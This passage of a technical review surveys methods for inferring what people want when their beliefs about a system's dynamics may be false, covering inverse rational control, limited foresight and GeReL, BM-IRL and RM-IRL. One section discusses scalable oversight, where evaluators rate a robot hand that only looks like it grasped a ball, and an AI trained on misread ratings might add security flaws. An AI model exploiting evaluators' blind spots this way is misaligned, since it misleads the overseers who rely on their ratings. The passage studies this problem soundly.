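A person can succeed in more than one way. If λ is 2 and the cursor is 3 cm right of centre, placing the hand 3 cm left of centre stops the cursor, while placing it 4 cm left of centre moves the cursor back towards the centre at 2 cm per second. Sadeghi and colleagues call the first strategy velocity control, because the person only wants the cursor to be still, and the second position control, because the person wants it in the middle.

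The researchers simulated position control and velocity control with an optimal controller, changing only which errors it tried to avoid. The cursor swung back and forth around the centre under position control, but drifted slowly or rested almost anywhere on the screen under velocity control. The researchers then told some people which strategy to use and checked that these patterns identified it. Monkeys can't be given such instructions, so the researchers used the patterns to infer the monkeys' objectives only after this check. Testing the patterns on people is a better check than a simulation because real people were following a known objective in their own way.

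The check covers the objective but not the belief. A person might want the cursor in the centre but think that its velocity is λ(0.8x + p). With the cursor at 3 cm and the hand at −3 cm, they expect the cursor to return at 1.2 cm per second, but it stays still. At that moment, they look the same as someone using velocity control. If they kept the mistaken belief, an observer who assumed they knew the true dynamics could infer the wrong objective. Practice makes such a mistaken belief less likely in this task, because the person can easily see that the cursor doesn't return.

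### Is the animal doing its best with what it believes?

Inverse rational control attributes suboptimal behaviour to mistaken beliefs and unusual preferences, along with some randomness in choice. When Cashin-Garbutt asked whether researchers can assume that animals are rational, Pitkow said they cannot, but often do. An animal might also perform poorly because its brain is too small for the best strategy, and the resulting errors in planning can look like false beliefs.

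The task in *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* (2020) can show whether an animal is using a state belief at all, without a full model fit. Only one of two sites can give rewards at any time, and it does not reward every attempt. After each attempt, the active site may switch. A single reward proves that the current site is active, so ten rewards in a row prove no more than one. An animal that infers the hidden state should therefore tolerate the same number of failures before leaving whether it has had one reward or ten, while an animal that adds up rewards and subtracts failures will stay longer after ten.

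Even an animal that has state beliefs may not update them fully. *Frugal inference for control* (2025) penalizes an agent for the information its belief contains about the world, as well as for missing a target and for moving. The agent knows the true dynamics but may choose a less accurate state belief to save effort. Suppose a forager of this kind sees the red cue from the earlier example, and its probability of food rises from 0.34 to only 0.50 instead of 0.72. Inverse rational control, which assumes full updating, would infer that the animal thinks this red is about twice as likely over a full box as over an empty one, when the animal knows it is five times as likely.

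Animals may also change strategy partway through a session. In *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a real monkey foraging at three boxes. They assumed that the monkey had already learned the boxes' correct dynamics, and used a simulator of the task to calculate its state beliefs, which behaved much like timers running at different speeds for different boxes. Their model allowed for switches between three policies, and they found that the monkey's strategy changed over time. A method that fits a single θ to the whole session would average over these changes. Some of the apparent changes in strategy could instead have come from changes in the monkey's beliefs about how the boxes worked, which the analysis ruled out by assumption.

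A more radical alternative is to describe the animal's memory without inferring its beliefs. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (2026) infers small finite-state controllers, which have a few internal states and rules for moving between them. In one test, an artificial agent added up the digits it received and chose its next action according to whether the total was odd or even. From 50 sequences of 100 steps, the method perfectly reconstructed the agent's decision process with three internal states, without information about how the agent or its environment worked.

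The forager that reopens a box after two steps could be a controller of this kind, with one internal state for each step since the last opening and no belief about how often food appears. Without colour cues, it would behave the same way as the animal with mistaken beliefs. But if the red cue appeared after only one step, the animal with mistaken beliefs would raise its probability of food from 0.20 to 0.56 and open the box at once, while the animal that was only counting would wait.

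## Whether a false belief is the right explanation, 2019 onward

The wrong explanation of someone's behaviour can lead to a wrong idea of what they want. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still finishes late. The student misjudged how long the work would take, which is a false belief about dynamics. An observer who instead thinks the student gives too much weight to the present might infer that they enjoy long nights of writing. A computer acting on that conclusion could delete the half-finished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

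Methods that estimate believed dynamics risk mistaking poor planning for a false belief. Reddy and colleagues assume that people perform badly mainly because they are wrong about the dynamics, and set aside faults in planning and judgement. If a person understands the physics but plans poorly, the method may still fit the behaviour well, because the estimated belief shifts to make up for the poor planning.

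### Four drivers and a wall

Suppose a cart rolls along a track at 3 metres per second. Each second, the driver either coasts or brakes, and braking reduces the speed by 1 metre per second before the cart moves. The driver gains 1 point for each metre of progress and loses 10 points for every metre per second of speed when the cart hits a wall. A wall comes into view 3 metres ahead. A driver who knows how the brake works and plans to the end brakes three times. The cart rolls 2 metres, then 1, and stops at the wall.

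A short-sighted driver knows exactly how the brake works but looks only one second ahead. Coasting gains 3 metres in that second without hitting anything, so they coast. An overconfident driver plans to the end but thinks one second of braking stops the cart, so they also coast, expecting to stop at the wall. A slow driver knows what to do but acts a second late. All three coast, then brake, then hit the wall at 2 metres per second. An observer who can adjust only what a driver believes about the dynamics will conclude that all three think the brake cuts the cart's speed by at least 3 metres per second, which is true only of the overconfident driver.

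Two more tasks distinguish them. In one, the wall comes into view only 1 metre ahead, and the driver can steer into sand for a penalty of 5. In the other, the brakes are disconnected, and the driver chooses a branch before the cart starts. The smooth branch has a wall after 3 metres. The bumpy branch has no wall but carries a penalty of 2.

| Driver | Wall 3 metres ahead | Wall 1 metre ahead, with sand | Choice of branch, no brakes |
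|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the brake and plans to the end | Brakes and stops in time | Steers into the sand | Bumpy |
| Short-sighted | Coasts, brakes, crashes | Steers into the sand | Smooth, and crashes |
| Overconfident | Coasts, brakes, crashes | Brakes and crashes | Bumpy |
| Slow | Coasts, brakes, crashes | Coasts and crashes | Bumpy |

To choose between these explanations, the observer has to fit each one to the first task and see which predicts the other tasks. A closer fit to the first task would not distinguish them. The choice also affects how to help the driver. Explaining the brake would help the overconfident driver, but the short-sighted driver already understands it and needs a prompt to brake sooner.

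### Looking only part of the way ahead

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) attributes failed plans to limited planning rather than false beliefs. It models a person who searches for a plan for a limited time, acts on the partial plan, and then searches again. Such a person can reach a dead end even when they know how everything works, and an observer who allows for this can still infer their goal from the failed plan.

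*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested limited foresight on real people. In one task, 52 people guided a simulated pedestrian across roads, and in another, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway. The model for the crossing task contains four policies, which explicitly add up rewards over 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps respectively and use a learned estimate for later rewards. All four share one reward, and a neural network sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation.

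The researchers compared this limited-foresight method with a standard one that assumes people plan all the way to the end. They tested both on road layouts and traffic scenarios kept out of the training data. The action the standard method rated most likely matched what people did 54.9% of the time in the crossing task and 62.9% in the overtaking task. With limited foresight, the matches rose to 64.7% and 71.8%.

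This is good evidence against unlimited foresight, but it does not rule out false beliefs, because the standard method allowed for neither limited foresight nor false beliefs. A pedestrian who thinks cars are slower than they are may also step out too early. The cart example suggests that the two can be told apart by looking at cars one second away, which someone with a false belief about speed should still misjudge and someone who only plans a short way ahead should not.

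### Ignoring what is in plain view

People may also plan with a simplified version of dynamics they understand. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied this with mazes in which people moved a dot to a goal past seven obstacles. The whole maze was visible, so nobody needed to guess where the obstacles were. The researchers proposed that people nevertheless plan with only some of them. They call the chosen set a construal, c, and it gives the planner these dynamics:

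P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ Πᵢ φᵢ(s′ | s, a), for the effects i in c

Each φᵢ describes one effect, such as an obstacle blocking a move. An obstacle outside the construal blocks nothing in the plan, although it still blocks the dot in the maze. The value of a construal is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where U(π_c) is how well the resulting plan works in the real maze and |c| is the number of effects the person has to consider.

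Suppose obstacle A is in a person's way, and ignoring it means taking 14 steps instead of 10. Obstacle B is in a far corner. If each step subtracts 1 and each obstacle considered subtracts 1, then considering neither obstacle is worth −14, considering both is worth −12, and considering only A is worth −11, so the best construal leaves out B. An observer who took this construal as a full account of the person's beliefs would conclude that the person thinks they can walk through B.

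Ho and colleagues used several measures of what people had considered. After each of 12 mazes, 161 people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and they gave higher ratings to obstacles that were worth including according to the theory. In another experiment, 78 people had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze. Some of these obstacles lay far from the best route but mattered for choosing it, and the theory predicted that people would remember them. It predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

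People might remember an obstacle just because they saw it or passed it. The researchers therefore showed 88 other people the same patterns without asking them to plan, and had 80 more follow a trail of markers along an earlier participant's route. The theory still helped explain the planners' memories after the researchers controlled for these groups' answers. It also held up against ten other predictors, including several based on distance and on searching through possible moves. These experiments measured attention and memory, so they are indirect evidence about the dynamics people planned with.

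If the theory is right, it is a problem for inverse soft Q-learning, which estimates one set of believed dynamics from many tasks. A person who simplifies will plan with different dynamics when the goal changes. For example, if the goal moves to B's corner, the person will include B in the plan. Combining data from many tasks would then blend several simplifications into a single belief that the person never held.

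In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) turned the theory into a method for inferring what a person tends to overlook. In their simulated driving task, a car on ice slips sideways 40% of the time. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one patch but avoids another, while a driver with a strong tendency crosses both and risks hitting parked cars. Someone who believed ice was not slippery would have no reason to treat the patches differently, so a fixed false belief and selective attention predict different behavior.

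The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to recover each driver's tendencies from 125 trips. They recovered the tendencies well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars. The consequences of hitting a parked car are so severe that drivers nearly always have to consider it, and their trips therefore contain little evidence of any tendency to overlook parked cars.

Banerjee and colleagues also asked whether an unusual reward could explain the same behaviour. They gave the observer the true rewards and let it adjust the driver's randomness and discount rate and add bonuses for driving on ice. The best fit was still noisier than the observed driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also favoured one of two ice patches that the driver had crossed about equally often. The comparison did not include a fixed false belief about ice. All the drivers were simulated, including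 those in a later test on road scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo.

### Learning the fault instead of naming it

Because there are so many possible faults, an observer might prefer to learn how a person plans without first assuming a particular fault. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, the observer learned how the person plans either from tasks with known rewards or by starting from a near-optimal planner. Both methods did better on average than fixed assumptions about planning, but the gains depended heavily on the kind of person simulated.

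Learning the planner made little difference when people were short-sighted but made no random errors. A planner learned from known rewards led to 81% of the maximum reward, compared with 83% for a network that assumed perfect planning. When short-sighted people also made random errors, the figures were 96% and 78%.

The researchers also replaced the network with an exact calculation that wrongly assumed perfect planning. For people who made no random errors, this led to 88% of the maximum reward if they were short-sighted and 98% if they were overconfident, both higher than with the learned planners. For overconfident people who also made random errors, it led to only 9%.

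The scoring may have hidden some mistakes. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming perfect planning often worked because people eventually reached the best square. An observer who identifies that square can score well without knowing how bad the other squares are. The learned planner is also a neural network, so nobody can tell from it whether a person is short-sighted or misinformed. If it were trained only on the first cart task, it could not distinguish the two.

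Knowing the type of fault can help an observer learn what a person wants. In one example from Chan and colleagues, a perfect planner moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the planner's preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can infer which reward the person prefers, provided they know that the person is an optimist.

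### How much a wrong explanation costs

An observer who only wants the reward may not need the right explanation. Written out, the bound that Hong and colleagues proved is

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × Eₛ[ D_KL( π\*(· | s; θ\*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ\*) ) ].

Here θ\* is the person's true reward and θ̃ is the inferred reward, each written as a list of numbers. The person's real policy is π\*, and the observer's assumed policy is π̃. The number c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value.

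With plenty of data, the observer's model at the true reward fits worse than a perfect model by exactly the divergence on the right. Switching to another reward can therefore improve the fit by at most that amount. If the best-fitting reward is a distance d from the true one, the improvement is at least cd²/2, so d² is at most 2/c times the divergence.

The bound does not depend on why the person behaves as they do. If a model that attributes false beliefs to a short-sighted person correctly predicts what they would do given their true reward, the inferred reward will be about right. But the observer does not know the true reward, so a good fit does not show that the model meets this condition. At the footbridge, the observer who inferred a cost of 2.5 fitted the choices perfectly. Given the true cost of 20, that observer's model predicts that the walker will cross on under 1% of evenings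 instead of the actual 88%, a divergence of about 4.

The bound also relies on the policy responding smoothly to the reward. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in a three-by-three grid, where going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could therefore have either of two quite different rewards.

Without this condition, tiny distortions can do great damage. Suppose someone wants a dial near 0 but has an odd attraction to the exact setting 1. The attraction covers such a narrow range that it hardly changes their policy. But an observer who happens to see only that setting will conclude that the person wants the dial high. Hong and colleagues prove that they can construct such a person for any set of recorded actions. They consider the case unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks have to coincide with the recorded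 actions.

Their experiments included more natural errors. On the grids with lava, short-sighted people tend to stop at the near, safe square. An observer who overlooks their short-sightedness would tend to underestimate how much they value the distant goal. Overlooking a false belief about slipping leads to the opposite error. In Lunar Lander, some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly. The errors in the inferred reward again stayed small when the real and assumed policies were close.

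The researchers also trained a policy to imitate landings by ten real people, who often crashed before they moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues attribute these crashes to a failure to allow for gravity. They then mixed the imitation with a near-optimal policy and used the result as the observer's model. The more of the imitation they included, the more accurate the inferred reward became. The mixture would probably have helped whether people misunderstood gravity or reacted too slowly, so this result is evidence that predicting behaviour better improves reward inference, but it does not show why people crashed.

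### Beliefs about what an AI system did

People who rate the behaviour of AI systems can also have false beliefs. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall an experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people gave it a good rating because they thought it had grasped the ball. Using that rating as given rewards the wrong behaviour, but a designer who knows what the people believed can tell from it that they want the hand to grasp the ball.

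Lang and Forré assume that an evaluator cares about certain features of behaviour and gives each a reward, R. The true value of a behaviour ξ and the rating of an observation o are

value(ξ) = Σ_ω λ_ω(ξ) R_ω

rating(o) = Σ_ω ε_ω(o) R_ω

Here λ_ω is how much of feature ω is really present, and ε_ω is how much the evaluator believes is present. The theory assumes both are known, and the goal is to recover R. One of the paper's examples, simplified here, uses three computer programs.

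| Program | What it really contains | What the evaluator thinks it contains | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Working code, security flaw | Working code | 3 |
| B | Working code, simple design | Working code, simple design | 4 |
| C | Working code, security flaw | Working code, security flaw | −2 |

The ratings imply that working code is worth 3, simplicity 1 and a security flaw −5. Program A is therefore worth −2, although the evaluator rated it 3. Without program C, the ratings would fit any value for the flaw, even a positive one, and an AI system trained on the inferred reward might add flaws. The designer can still infer the flaw's value if the evaluator misses some flaws, as long as the evaluator catches others and the designer knows which ones the evaluator missed. A designer who assumed that the evaluator noticed everything would see programs with identical features rated 3 and −2,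 and might attribute the difference to noise.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings determine the value of every possible behaviour. This holds if every possible combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator believed they saw. For example, a simple working program with a security flaw has the believed features of B plus those of C minus those of A, so its value is 4 − 2 − 3 = −1.

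These beliefs differ from beliefs about physics because they concern something that has already happened. A pilot's belief about inertia affects their actions through a plan, so an observer has to account for the planning to infer the belief. An evaluator only judges what they saw, so the theory doesn't need to model how far ahead they plan. But it does assume that their ratings accurately add up what they believe they saw. The two kinds of belief can still interact. For example, someone who overestimates a robot car's brakes may rate a near miss highly.

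A designer will rarely know exactly which features an evaluator has in mind. If the designer's model lists two kinds of security flaw that the evaluator thinks of as one, the model can still represent the evaluator's wishes by giving both kinds the same value. Lang and Forré say that one model covers another if it can reproduce every pairing of values and ratings that the other allows. They prove that if a covering model is also complete, any reward in it that reproduces the ratings gives the correct value for every behaviour.

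The extra detail can leave more questions open. If the evaluator has only ever spotted one kind of flaw, the ratings give no information about the other unless the designer assumes that both count equally. Even with covering, the designer still needs to know the evaluator's blind spots, because the model has to reflect what the evaluator believed about each program.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) addresses a related kind of partial knowledge. It bounds the error in a reward learned from people's comparisons when a computer infers the system's state using an imperfect model of the environment. The inaccurate beliefs come from that model, whereas Lang and Forré study the evaluator's own mistakes.

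To build a covering model, Lang and Forré suggest using large general-purpose AI models. A capable model's internal activity would represent the features actually present. The internal activity of the same model prompted to think like a typical evaluator, or of an earlier, less capable version, would represent what the evaluator believed. The designer would fit a reward to the ratings using the representation of the evaluator's beliefs, then apply it to the capable model's internal activity. Lang and Forré have not tested the proposal. They note that a model can imitate a person in its answers while its internal activity still reflects what the person missed.

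## Joint estimation with a prior on the person's accuracy, 2020–2023

In Lang and Forré's theory, the designer already knows what the evaluator believes. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tried to infer both what people want from a robot and how they think it works, using only their ratings of its behaviour. Ratings leave the same ambiguity as the walker's choices at the footbridge. A prior can resolve this ambiguity, but the answer then depends on whether the prior suits the person.

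### Rating a misunderstood robot

One of Gong and Zhang's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. Its owner doesn't know this, sees it clean every room except the living room, and gives it a low rating. An algorithm that assumes the owner understands the robot could conclude that they want it to go into the living room and get stuck.

Gong and Zhang's method, GeReL, assumes that the rater has in mind a soft-optimal policy for the robot, based on the rater's reward and believed dynamics. The rating depends on how well the robot's n recorded actions match that policy:

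predicted rating = top rating × ( π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ) )^(1/n)

A robot that takes three actions, each with a probability of 0.9 under this policy, gets a rating of 4.5 on a five-point scale. If the third action has a probability of only 0.1, the rating falls to 2.2.

The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the weights have a Gaussian prior. Each set of believed transition probabilities has a Dirichlet prior, which can act like a count of imagined attempts. For the footbridge, a prior equivalent to ten crossings with four falls would mildly favour a slip rate of 0.4, and one equivalent to 1,000 crossings with 400 falls would make rates far from 0.4 very unlikely.

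Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination of weights and beliefs, but calculating it exactly is too difficult. GeReL therefore uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the true one. The algorithm draws sample rewards and beliefs from the simpler distribution, calculates the ratings each would produce, and shifts the distribution towards samples that match the real ratings while keeping it close to the prior.

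To simplify the calculation, GeReL treats the reward and the beliefs as independent in this distribution. But at the footbridge they depend on each other, since a lower slip rate p requires a higher cost of a fall C. A distribution without this dependence cannot spread along the curve pC = 1. It would tend to concentrate on a short stretch of the curve, making the answer look more certain than it is.

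Gong and Zhang accept that more than one answer can fit the ratings. They argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies when the observer doesn't know how people turn beliefs and rewards into behaviour. GeReL fixes that rule in advance, which removes some of the ambiguity, but they rely on assumptions about the form of the answer to deal with the rest.

### Simulated raters and a coffee robot

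The first test used a grid of 49 squares with a reward of 5 in one corner and a penalty of 5 in another. Some simulated raters thought the robot's "up" and "down" commands were reversed, and others had all four directions wrong. Gong and Zhang compared GeReL with a variant of SERD adapted to ratings and with two methods that assumed the person's beliefs were correct. One was GeReL with its beliefs fixed at the true dynamics, and the other was a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that used demonstrations instead of ratings. The table gives each estimate's distance from the truth, so lower is better.

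| Method | Reward error, up and down reversed | Belief error, up and down reversed | Reward error, all directions wrong | Belief error, all directions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| SERD variant | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL with correct beliefs assumed | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Standard method | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

When up and down were reversed, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs inferred roughly the opposite of what the raters wanted. Gong and Zhang attribute the SERD variant's larger errors to the soft Bellman equation, which smooths out differences in value. The test favoured GeReL because the simulated ratings had the Gaussian noise it assumes, and the reward depended only on the distances to two corners, which left few alternative rewards to consider.

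Gong and Zhang then recruited two groups of 20 people online, one to rate a humanoid robot and the other a simpler mobile robot, and kept 12 valid responses from each. The robot had to fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella would keep it dry but might make it spill the coffee. In the simulation the humanoid was less likely to spill, but people expected the reverse, rating its risk of spilling at 3.58 out of 5 compared with 2.92 for the mobile robot (p = 0.047). They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet, at 3.67 compared with 2.83 (p = 0.027).

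GeReL inferred the direction of both differences correctly from people's ratings of seven recordings. When it assumed that people's beliefs were correct, it inferred that they cared more about the mobile robot getting wet. Getting both directions right is encouraging but weak evidence, since random guessing would do so about one time in four. The comparison also uses group averages, so it does not show that GeReL recovered any individual's beliefs. Gong and Zhang used few recordings so that people would not learn how the robots worked from watching them. An owner who rates a robot for months would learn, but GeReL assumes that beliefs stay fixed.

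### Changing the belief and watching the feedback

*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested the premise behind GeReL with 211 people. Participants helped plan an elf's route across a grid, around holes, to a cookie. The researchers told some people, chosen at random, that the ground was stable and told the others that it was slippery near the holes. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf carry out a plan, so they could not learn by watching whether the ground was slippery. They gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging parts of a route to correct it, or placing obstacles that made the elf replan.

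Telling people that the ground was stable lowered their estimates of the risk of slipping by 1.33 standard deviations on grassy maps and 0.92 on icy ones. People who thought slipping was more likely favoured routes closer to those that suit slippery ground, and the researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. Switching from ratings to corrections would therefore probably not remove the problem.

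The analysis attributes about 55% of the instructions' effect on feedback on grassy maps, and about a third on icy maps, to the measured change in belief. The rest may reflect a wish to follow the instructions, or beliefs that a single five-point question did not capture. This split is less certain than the overall effect because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the beliefs. The study supports the idea that false beliefs distort feedback, but it did not test a method for inferring those beliefs.

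### A prior that rewards accuracy

Wei and colleagues also estimate reward and belief together, but from recorded actions instead of ratings. Given the parameters θ_R for the reward and θ_B for the believed dynamics, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ_R, θ_B | data) ∝ Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ; θ_R, θ_B) × P(θ_R, θ_B).

The product measures how well a reward and belief explain the expert's actions. The prior is

P(θ_R, θ_B) ∝ exp( λ Σₜ log B(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ; θ_B) ).

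The prior favours beliefs under which the recorded transitions were likely, and λ sets how strongly. When λ is zero, all beliefs are equally plausible under the prior. When λ is large, the prior makes it almost certain that the expert knows how the world responds, at least in the recorded situations. This prior makes large mistakes less plausible than small ones, whereas the action-intent prior of Reddy and colleagues limits the kinds of mistake a person can make.

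Taking logarithms turns the problem into maximising

Σₜ [ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ_R, θ_B) + λ log B(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ; θ_B) ].

At λ = 1 this is the quantity SERD maximises when it assumes the demonstrator's beliefs are true. Wei and colleagues instead compare SERD to their method with almost no prior, which seems to undersell SERD.

They also prove that some prior is necessary. Suppose a reward R and belief B explain the expert's actions, with long-run values V. For any other belief B′, the reward

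R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ [ B′(s′ | s, a) − B(s′ | s, a) ] V(s′)

leads to exactly the same actions. If the new belief makes an action's consequences look 5 units better, the new reward takes 5 units off that action. The footbridge is a simple case of this trade-off.

### The footbridge with a prior

Suppose years of evenings have established that pC = 1, and that people really fall on 40% of crossings. The prior's strength can be measured in crossings, as n, which is λ times the number recorded. It adds

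n × [ 0.4 log p + 0.6 log(1 − p) ]

to the score of each believed slip rate p, and this is highest at 0.4.

If the observer has no other information about C, the best estimate is p = 0.4 and C = 2.5 for every n above zero. Even a prior worth one crossing selects this pair, because the choices don't favor any other. The estimate is the same as under rational expectations, but the observer can now report some uncertainty. If every doubling of C is equally plausible beforehand, a prior worth 10 crossings gives a 95% range for C of 1.4 to 6.0, and a prior worth 1,000 crossings gives a range of 2.3 to 2.7. The overconfident walker's true C is 20, which is outside both ranges.

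The estimate moves gradually only if another term in the score opposes the change. Suppose the walker's family thinks the harm from a fall, C, is about 20, give or take a factor of two. The observer then subtracts ½ × [ log(C/20) / log 2 ]² from the score and looks for the point on the curve pC = 1 with the highest score.

| Strength of the accuracy prior, in crossings | Estimated belief p | Estimated cost C | Value of the bridge over the road at the true rate |
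|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 20 | −5.0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 16.8 | −3.7 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 9.1 | −0.7 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 5.5 | +0.8 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 2.9 | +1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 2.5 | +2.0 |

A wheelchair that acted on these estimates would switch from the road to the bridge at a strength of about seven crossings. Each increase in strength makes the estimate worse for the overconfident walker, but corrects the family's mistaken guess about someone who knows the true slip rate and hardly minds falling. Both people cross on 88% of evenings, so the observer cannot tell from their choices which strength to use.

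The effect of λ also depends on the amount of data. With λ at 0.1, the prior is worth about 9 crossings when 88 are recorded and 880 when 8,800 are recorded. The estimate would therefore drift towards the true slip rate as the record grew, even if the walker's belief never changed.

### Adjusting reward and belief in turn

Wei and colleagues search for the single most probable pair of reward and belief. Their main algorithm, BM-IRL, uses simulated experience because solving the soft Bellman equation exactly after every adjustment to the pair is impractical for a simulated robot with continuous movements.

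In each cycle, the algorithm first improves a policy for the current reward, partly using experience simulated under the current believed dynamics. It then simulates two sets of futures from situations in the expert's record, one starting with the expert's action and the other with an action the policy would choose. It adjusts the reward so that the expert's futures receive more and the policy's receive less. Finally, it adjusts the believed dynamics so that the expert's actions lead to more valuable states and the policy's actions to less valuable ones, while keeping the recorded transitions likely.

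The last adjustment can go wrong if the prior is weak, because the algorithm can explain any action by assuming that the expert expected it to lead to a high-reward state. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this on a five-by-five grid where an expert travelled from the lower left corner to the upper right and could not move diagonally. With λ at 0.001, the estimated dynamics often included diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. These became rarer at 0.5 and rarer still at 10.

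The researchers expressed the reward as probabilities over squares, with all of the true probability on the goal. The estimated probability on the goal was 0.21 when λ was 0.001, 0.43 when λ was 0.5 and 0.41 when λ was 10. A two-stage method, which estimated the dynamics first and then held them fixed, gave 0.36. The expert in this test understood the grid, so a prior that favoured accuracy was bound to help. An expert who believed diagonal moves were possible would have been a harder test.

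### Why trust in the expert produces caution

The most original part of the paper is its argument that a strong prior makes the learned policy robust to errors in the model. Wei and colleagues rewrite the fit to the expert's actions, with later actions discounted, as

fit = (expert's average total reward) − (average V at the start) + (gap in value between B and T along the expert's path).

If λ is large, the believed dynamics B closely match the true dynamics T wherever the expert went, so the gap almost vanishes. The algorithm can improve the fit by lowering V, the learned policy's expected value. Changing B on the expert's path would make the recorded transitions less likely, so the algorithm lowers V by making B's outcomes worse in places the expert did not go. The policy therefore has to do well even if unfamiliar actions turn out badly.

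Suppose an expert always takes a corridor worth 5 instead of a door. The door leads to a room worth 10 with probability q and otherwise to a dead end worth 0. If q were 0.5, the two options would be equally good and the expert would take the corridor only half the time. If q were 0, the expert would take it 99% of the time. With these rewards fixed, q = 0 fits the expert's choices best, and a robot that learned from the expert would avoid the door.

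This is sensible caution for a robot, but it is poor evidence about the expert's beliefs. The expert might have taken the corridor out of habit, or never have noticed the door. The method's second algorithm, RM-IRL, uses the expert's choices even less directly to infer what the expert believed. It keeps the part of the adjustment that makes the policy's own actions look worse and drops the part that makes the expert's look better. RM-IRL is also simpler and more stable.

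Wei and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference in performance between the learned policy and the expert:

difference ≤ ε_π / (1 − γ) + γ(K + 1)R_max √(2ε_B) / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_π measures how badly the policy predicts the expert's actions, and ε_B is the average divergence of the estimated dynamics from the true ones where the expert went. R_max limits the size of the reward, and K limits how much more often the policy visits any situation than the expert does. The bound is very loose. With γ at 0.99, the value used in the main experiments, a divergence of just 0.0001 makes the bound larger than any difference that could occur.

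The bound also shows that good performance and an accurate account of the expert's beliefs can conflict. If an expert has a false belief and the algorithm recovers it perfectly, ε_B is large and the guarantee is weaker.

### What the benchmarks tested

The main experiments used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each robot, Wei and colleagues used three sets of recorded transitions of different quality, giving nine settings. The algorithms also received ten recordings of an expert, but they could not act in the simulator itself while learning. The researchers weighted the fit to recorded transitions 100 times as heavily as the part of the belief update that came from the expert's choices, so they assumed that the expert's beliefs were very accurate.

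BM-IRL and RM-IRL outperformed the competing methods in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two. In the remaining setting, a two-stage method that penalises uncertainty did clearly better. The recorded transitions in that setting covered little of what the expert did, and Wei and colleagues suspect that planning for the worst case made their algorithms too cautious. BM-IRL beat RM-IRL in seven settings, but its performance sometimes swung between nearly optimal and mediocre during training.

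These scores measure how much reward the learned policy collected in the real simulator. The experts were programs trained in that simulator, so they had no mistaken human beliefs to recover, and the researchers did not compare the estimated dynamics with anything an expert believed. The results support the method as a way to copy skilled behaviour from limited data, but they do not show that it could infer why a person overshoots a target or crosses a slippery bridge. Wei and colleagues leave priors suited to biased human demonstrators for future work.

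### Later and related work

Some later research is similarly cautious but does not model the expert's beliefs. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) trains a policy to imitate an expert under the worst dynamics within a fixed distance of those in the data. If the recorded slip rate were 0.4 and the distance 0.1, training would cover rates from 0.3 to 0.5. The researcher sets that distance without using the expert's choices. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) infers rewards from recorded data using deliberately low estimates of the value of unfamiliar actions.

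Most Bayesian methods still treat the dynamics as known. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates a distribution over rewards with fixed transition probabilities, and discusses inferring both only in an appendix.

*Learning An Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) applies a closely related method to drivers. It first appeared in March 2023, slightly before BM-IRL, and the journal version came out in 2025. It estimates both how a driver following another car thinks the situation will respond to their actions and what the driver prefers to observe. Drivers are more likely than the MuJoCo experts to have false beliefs, but their behavior is still ambiguous, since a driver who leaves a long gap may underestimate the brakes or may just like more space.

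## Data that separate beliefs from rewards, 2018–2026

When two explanations fit the same choices, a prior can favor one but adds no evidence that it is right. New observations can provide that evidence. For example, after seeing how well the brakes work, a driver who leaves a long gap because they like space will probably keep doing so, while one who underestimated the brakes may follow more closely. Economists have worked out in some detail which observations would separate beliefs from rewards, and what an observer must assume in each case.

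### Counting the unknowns

Rawat and Rust count what an observer has to find and what a complete record of choices supplies. With |S| states and |A| actions, the record supplies |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, because the choice probabilities in each state sum to one. The unknowns number

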